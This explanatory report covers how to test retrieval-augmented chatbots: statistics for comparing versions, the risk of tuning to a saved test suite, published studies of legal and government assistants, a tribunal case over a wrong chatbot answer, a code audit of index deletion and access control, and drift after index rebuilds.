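| Clear improvement | 5 | 0 | 6% |
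| Many changes in both directions | 12 | 7 | 36% |

The last column assumes that each changed result is equally likely to go in either direction. Both rows have the same pass rates, but the first is much better evidence of an improvement. If the bank gets the results in the second row, it should also find out why seven scenarios stopped passing.

By the same calculation, the coffee shop's increase from 8 to 10 passes out of 10 is weak evidence that its assistant improved. If both scans used the same ten questions, two results changed, and two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance. The replies are stronger evidence because they show that the assistant stopped making specific mistakes.

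*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes two further checks from an earlier study by Kaplan (2026). One compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. The bank could do this by running the suite twice on the old version. The other uses a change with a known effect, so the bank could also run the suite on a copy without the disputes document. If the suite can't distinguish that copy from the original, it probably won't detect smaller faults either.

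Comparing many versions also makes a false alarm more likely. Six versions make 15 pairs. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons are independent, there is a 54% chance of at least one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) examined six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both question-by-question comparison and a correction for the number of pairs. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by 15.

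#### Deciding when to block a change

Giskard's example script blocks a new version after a single failure. That rule works for a small suite whose failures someone has already checked. If a suite has 60 scenarios and the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly failing each acceptable reply, the script would block 45% of versions whose replies are all acceptable.

Giskard notes that teams with large suites often set a minimum pass rate instead. But a version that gives every customer the wrong dispute window might still pass 59 of 60 scenarios. The bank could require a short list of questions to pass every time and set a minimum rate for the others. Rerunning a failed scenario a few times before blocking the change would make sense.

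### Tuning to a saved suite

A saved suite becomes weaker evidence once engineers use it to improve the assistant. Suppose the scan finds that the assistant agrees when a customer wrongly says card replacement is free. An engineer adds "Replacing a card costs 12 euros" to the prompt, and the scenario passes. The assistant may still agree with a customer who says transfers outside the euro area are free.

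If the engineers fix all 12 failures in this way, the assistant will pass all 60 questions. The 4.9% bound won't apply to that result, because they changed the assistant to pass these particular questions. The failure rate on new questions could be almost as high as before.

This can happen even if nobody reads the questions. Suppose the engineers try 20 prompts and keep the one with the highest score. If every prompt has a true pass rate of 80% and their results vary independently, the best score on 60 questions will typically be close to 90%. The winning prompt's extra points came from luck, and it would probably score about 80% on a new set of questions.

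To get a fair estimate, the bank can set aside a second suite and run it only after the engineers have finished. The two suites should use different documents where possible, since closely related questions would show the engineers what the final test covers. With only five documents, the bank can't do this, so it should at least write new questions about different facts. Once someone uses the failures in the second suite to change the assistant, the bank needs new questions for the next estimate.

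The old suite is still useful for checking that past mistakes haven't returned, but its rules need updating when the documents change. If the bank shortens its dispute window from 120 days to 90, a saved scenario may still list 120 as the correct answer and fail an assistant that gives the new deadline.

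## What does a scan miss in a system that people use?

A scan can miss errors in the documents themselves, citations that don't support the answer, deleted text that is still in the index, and leaks of documents to people who shouldn't see them. It also can't cover changes that happen after it finishes. Experts, users and code reviewers have found most of these problems in real systems, usually by slower and more expensive methods.

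### Answers that fit the wrong document

Two large legal publishers in the United States sell research tools that use RAG. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations in 2023, and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed in 2024 that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims on three of the companies' products.

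The researchers, most of them at Stanford, publicly registered 202 questions before running any, so they couldn't choose questions by their results. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exam preparation, 70 were about a particular court or a change in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into the tools in spring 2024 and graded the replies by hand. A reply counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. A reply counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer, didn't address the question or cited nothing.

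| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Over 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 |

Another grader, who hadn't seen the original grades, regraded 48 of the replies and agreed on 85% of them. GPT-4 without any documents hallucinated more than any of the three tools, so RAG seemed to help. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated much less often than Westlaw, but mainly because it gave so few complete answers. Westlaw's replies were the longest, at 350 words on average, which gave them more chances to include a false statement.

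A document-based scan would probably catch some of these errors. For example, when the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it named a real case by a different judge. Giskard's questions about absent topics are designed to find this kind of mistake.

Other errors would be much harder to catch. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The tool cited a real case that describes the old standard and that no court had overturned. An automated judge that compared the reply with that case would find support for the reply and could pass it. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal RAG, argues that an evaluation should also check the retrieved text against the law as it stood on the date in question.

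Magesh and colleagues judged the likely causes of the hallucinations by comparing the replies with the lists of documents that the tools had retrieved. Sources that didn't apply, such as overruled cases or cases from the wrong court, contributed to between 23% and 38% of hallucinations, depending on the tool. Sycophancy contributed to 6% at most, and the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises. Giskard's quality scan devotes one of its five families to false premises and none to whether a document is still valid, so its mix of questions would be a poor fit for these tools.

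Westlaw also repeated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. The researchers suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case marked as bad law. If so, the missing citations make it hardest for users to check the statements that are most likely to be wrong.

These error rates are now out of date. The tools changed during the study, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the results seem to describe older versions. The researchers also chose difficult questions and don't claim that lawyers would see the same rates in ordinary use.

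A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), compared ChatGPT and three legal products with lawyers on 200 questions about US law. All four scored within four points of each other and matched or beat the lawyers on accuracy, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025). But the test didn't include the market leaders, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so we can't compare its scores with the earlier ones to see whether the tools have improved.

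### What users and specialists noticed

GOV.UK Chat is a RAG assistant that answers questions using the British government's published guidance, which runs to hundreds of thousands of pages. Its developer, the Government Digital Service, ran two public pilots before the launch in May 2026. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app.

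Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that some people in the pilots phrased questions in ways that the assistant couldn't answer confidently, so they sometimes got no answer. The developers then let it ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. A scanner that generates clear questions from official guidance could easily have missed this problem, since its questions would include the details that real users left out. Some users also wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their personal records, which no test of the existing answers would have revealed.

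The Government Digital Service also reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools contributed to these scores, and staff scored 1,084 question-answer pairs by hand in the first pilot. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance, and many of the inaccurate answers were incomplete rather than false. But the 90% is the developer's own figure and an average across all topics, so accuracy could still be poor on a particular topic.

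Tax may be one. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked the public version some common tax questions and described the results in Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Here are three of them:

| Question | Reply | The group's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Does someone with £5,000 of bank interest need to complete a tax return? | It gave the £10,000 threshold and explained that other factors could still require a return | Comprehensive and useful |
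| Is there capital gains tax on giving a house to a sister? | No | Misleading, because the tax rules generally treat a gift as a sale at market value |
| Does someone with a £33,000 pension have to repay the winter fuel payment? | No | Possibly right, but it depends on the person's total taxable income |

A scanner could catch the second error if it sent the question and its judge had the guidance on gifts. The third error is harder to catch because the opening "no" is true for some people, and the chatbot later linked to the guidance with the conditions. Giskard's contradiction rule allows omissions, so its judge could easily pass this reply. A tax specialist would notice that a pensioner with other income might read only the first sentence.

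The group concluded that reliability on tax questions was below 90%, but the article doesn't give the number of questions or an error rate. The article is good evidence that these mistakes occur, but it doesn't show how often.

Citations are another weak point. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, describes a study it coordinated across 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists from 22 organisations assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems. These are general assistants, so the percentages don't apply to a bank's chatbot, but they are a reason to check separately whether each link supports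 the sentence it accompanies. A judge that reads only the text of a reply could pass a correct answer with a useless link.

### A wrong answer that reached a tribunal

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to an Air Canada web page stating that the airline didn't accept such requests after travel. Moffatt booked his flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

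Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, and that customers have no reason to know that one part is accurate and another isn't. It ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

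Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. It could have been a RAG system or a fixed script that someone wrote incorrectly, so the decision doesn't support citing this case as a failure of RAG, as people sometimes do.

A scan could have found this mistake, because the chatbot contradicted a published page. From that page, a generator could write "Can I apply for the bereavement fare after my trip?" and a judge would only need to check whether the reply says yes. But the scan would have to start from the right page. If it starts from 60 random pages on a 1,000-page site, it has a 6% chance of including the one on bereavement fares. An airline could improve those odds by always testing the pages where a wrong answer would cost a customer money.

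The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care, even though the chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy. A correct link is therefore a weak reason to dismiss a failure found in a scan. The tribunal didn't discuss testing, so the decision doesn't show whether a scan would have counted as reasonable care.

### How documents enter and leave the index

Some faults are easier to find by reading the code. In 2024, the security company Trail of Bits reviewed Ask Astro, an open-source RAG assistant that answers technical questions about software for managing data workflows. Its developers published it as an example for others to copy, so its faults could easily spread. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* reports four:

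| Fault | Possible effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a source didn't remove it from the index | The assistant keeps answering from false or withdrawn text | High |
| A database library handled some queries incorrectly | Users could read private documents if these were stored in the same database | Medium |
| The software processed discussion threads incorrectly | Text could disappear or seem to come from someone else | Low |
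| Users could manipulate the step that rewords questions | The system could produce too much text and run up costs | Low |

A scan that only asks questions may miss the first fault. Suppose the bank once published an offer of free card replacement and then deleted the page, but the offer is still in the index. If the scanner writes its questions from the bank's current documents, none of them will be about the offer. If it writes them from a copy of the index, it will treat the offer as true and pass an assistant that repeats it. The scan could still find the problem by luck, for instance if a question about the 12-euro fee leads the retriever to the old page. But comparing the index with the list of current documents would find it every time.

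The fault is also a security risk. Ask Astro's sources included public forums, and it treated most forum posts as equally authoritative to the official documentation. Anyone who can add text to an indexed source may be able to influence the answers, and deleting the text from the source may not undo the damage. Nouyep and colleagues found that the threats described in research on RAG security are concentrated at the stage where documents enter the system. A quality scan treats the documents as trustworthy, so it doesn't check for hostile text.

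Trail of Bits recommends that deletions and updates reach the index automatically and that people regularly review its contents. It also recommends testing the document-processing software with unusual and hostile inputs. The bank could test deletion by adding a document to a test copy of the system, deleting the document, and checking that the assistant can no longer retrieve it.

The code review of Ask Astro didn't measure how often the assistant gives wrong answers, and a system with perfect code could still wrongly tell customers they have 60 days. The severe rating for deleted sources partly reflects Ask Astro's purpose as an example project, which Trail of Bits wouldn't expect to have the moderation that a business needs.

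### Who may read which document

The database fault could expose private information in a system that holds more than the bank's five public documents. Suppose the bank adds a second assistant for its staff, which can also use internal documents about fraud checks. If both assistants share a database, a mistake in the access rules could let a customer see how the bank decides which payments to investigate.

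A groundedness check would pass that reply because the documents support every word, and the only fault is that it went to the wrong person. The scanner also normally calls the assistant through a single function, which may use an engineer's account with access to everything. A scan run from that account does not test what a customer or a junior employee could see.

To test the access rules, the bank can put a harmless made-up fact, such as a project called "Blue Lantern", in a document that only managers may read. It can then ask the assistant about the project as a customer, a branch employee and a manager. The customer and the employee should get no information about it, and the manager should get an answer. Without the manager's test, an assistant that couldn't find the document for anyone would seem to enforce the rules.

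The engineers should check the retrieved passages as well as the replies. If a restricted passage reaches the prompt when a customer asks a question, the system relies on the language model not to reveal it. The model might withhold the passage in the test but reveal it when a customer words the question differently. It is much safer for the software to pass the model only documents that the user is allowed to read.

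### Changes after the scan

A scan tests one combination of documents, software and model, and any of these can change the next day. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a paper on automating compliance checks, includes a case study of an advisory chatbot with 84,000 documents. The operators rebuilt its index regularly without retesting it. On a fixed set of 500 questions, the hallucination rate rose from 3.2% to 7.1% over three rebuilds in six weeks.

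The exact figures may be unreliable. The paper describes the rebuilds as weekly but counts only three in six weeks. The 7.1% rate would be 35.5 of the 500 questions, so it may be an average of several runs. The case still shows how a good result can go out of date even if no one changes the model or the prompt. New documents can cause this by displacing old ones in the retriever's results. For example, if the bank adds a document about loan payment disputes, the retriever may start returning it for questions about cards.

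Customers of a commercial product may not know that it has changed. Magesh and colleagues noticed that the legal tools' replies changed during their study, especially those of Lexis+ AI, but couldn't tell whether the cause was a new language model or the publisher's own engineering.

An automatic check can at least show when a scan is out of date. The system in *Governance-as-Code* detected the first rebuild by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a file that change when the file does. The bank could record hashes of its documents and prompts along with the versions of its language model, embedding model and software. When any of them changes, it should run its saved suite again. It also needs new questions for new documents, since the old suite can't test them.

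### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance generally covers more than the accuracy of answers. The OWASP LLM Top 10, a widely used list from a community of security practitioners, ranks the risks of language-model applications. Nouyep and colleagues explain that it covers these applications in general and doesn't describe the stages of a RAG system. Risks such as poisoned data and the disclosure of sensitive information are part of broader categories, so a team has to work out how they apply to its own index and retriever. A quality scan doesn't test for either of these risks. A vulnerability scan may test for some of the listed risks, but it can't confirm that deletions reach the index or that every user's access rights are correct.

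NIST's guide to risk assessment, as Nouyep and colleagues describe it, traces a chain from the source of a threat to its impact. A scan can provide evidence about part of that chain, such as whether the assistant gives a wrong dispute window, but it can't estimate how many customers would lose a refund as a result. A scan is closer to the benchmark tests covered in NIST's draft guidance.

The case study in *Governance-as-Code* gives a more concrete idea of the gap, because it checks the chatbot against the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Besides the untested rebuilds, it found these problems:

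- **Missing records.** The system didn't log a setting that controls how much its replies vary. Two customers could ask the same question and get contradictory advice, and nobody could later explain why.
- **Too little human review.** The chatbot answered 12,000 questions a day, and staff read 50 of the replies. The paper calculates that this was far too few to reliably detect a 5% drop in quality.
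- **No adversarial testing.** Nobody had tested how the chatbot responded to attacks.

A scan could help with the last of these, but asking the system questions wouldn't alone reveal the first two. Software found those by checking the system's records and settings, so a scanner is limited more by what it examines than by being automatic. The paper's tool reproduced all eight problems from an earlier manual audit, which is encouraging, but finding previously unknown problems would be stronger evidence.

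Automated tests are only one part of how the British government checks its assistant, GOV.UK Chat. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) also describes expert review of conversations and continuous monitoring after release. The developers worked with the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, which tried to make the assistant misbehave. Giskard likewise describes its own scans as neither exhaustive nor a certification.

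### What scans do better

Human evaluation is slow and expensive. Magesh and colleagues had to grade about 800 replies by hand, and their journal article appeared about a year after they ran the questions. By then, a lawyer choosing between the tools could no longer be sure that the results applied. With an automated scan, the bank can test its assistant, fix a mistake and test it again on the same day.

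This speed matters most when a team makes many small changes. The Government Digital Service calls automated evaluation the "backbone" of its work on GOV.UK Chat. It wants each change to improve at least one of six qualities, such as factual accuracy or completeness, without worsening the others. Asking experts to grade everything again after each change would be impractical for an assistant that covers so many pages. Automated tests probably contributed to the rise in accuracy from 76% to 90%, but the developers also credit better language models, so we can't tell how much the tests helped.

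There is less evidence that scans find serious faults before release. Giskard's coffee-shop scan found faults that the company had planted. The 500-question test in *Governance-as-Code* detected a decline that the operators had missed, but the chatbot was already answering customers. The test shows the value of asking the same questions repeatedly, since someone reading a few replies each week would struggle to notice a rise of four percentage points.

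Fast results are useful only if the judge's rule suits the system. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical support assistant at a government agency that can suggest solutions but can't carry them out. The developers took closed support tickets and had a language model judge the assistant's replies against what staff had done. The judge penalised the assistant for proposing fixes instead of performing them, and reported a hallucination rate of 60%. A person who checked 20 verdicts found the mistake, and the developers rewrote the rule. In a second check, about 76% of 21 verdicts were sound.

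The bank can combine the two approaches by turning mistakes that people find into scenarios. If a customer complains that the assistant gave the wrong transfer fee, someone who knows the policy can write the question and the rule for a correct answer. The GOV.UK Chat developers could do the same with the question about the winter fuel payment, using a rule that fails any reply that says "no" without first mentioning total income. After a specialist notices a problem once, the scanner can check for it every time the assistant changes.
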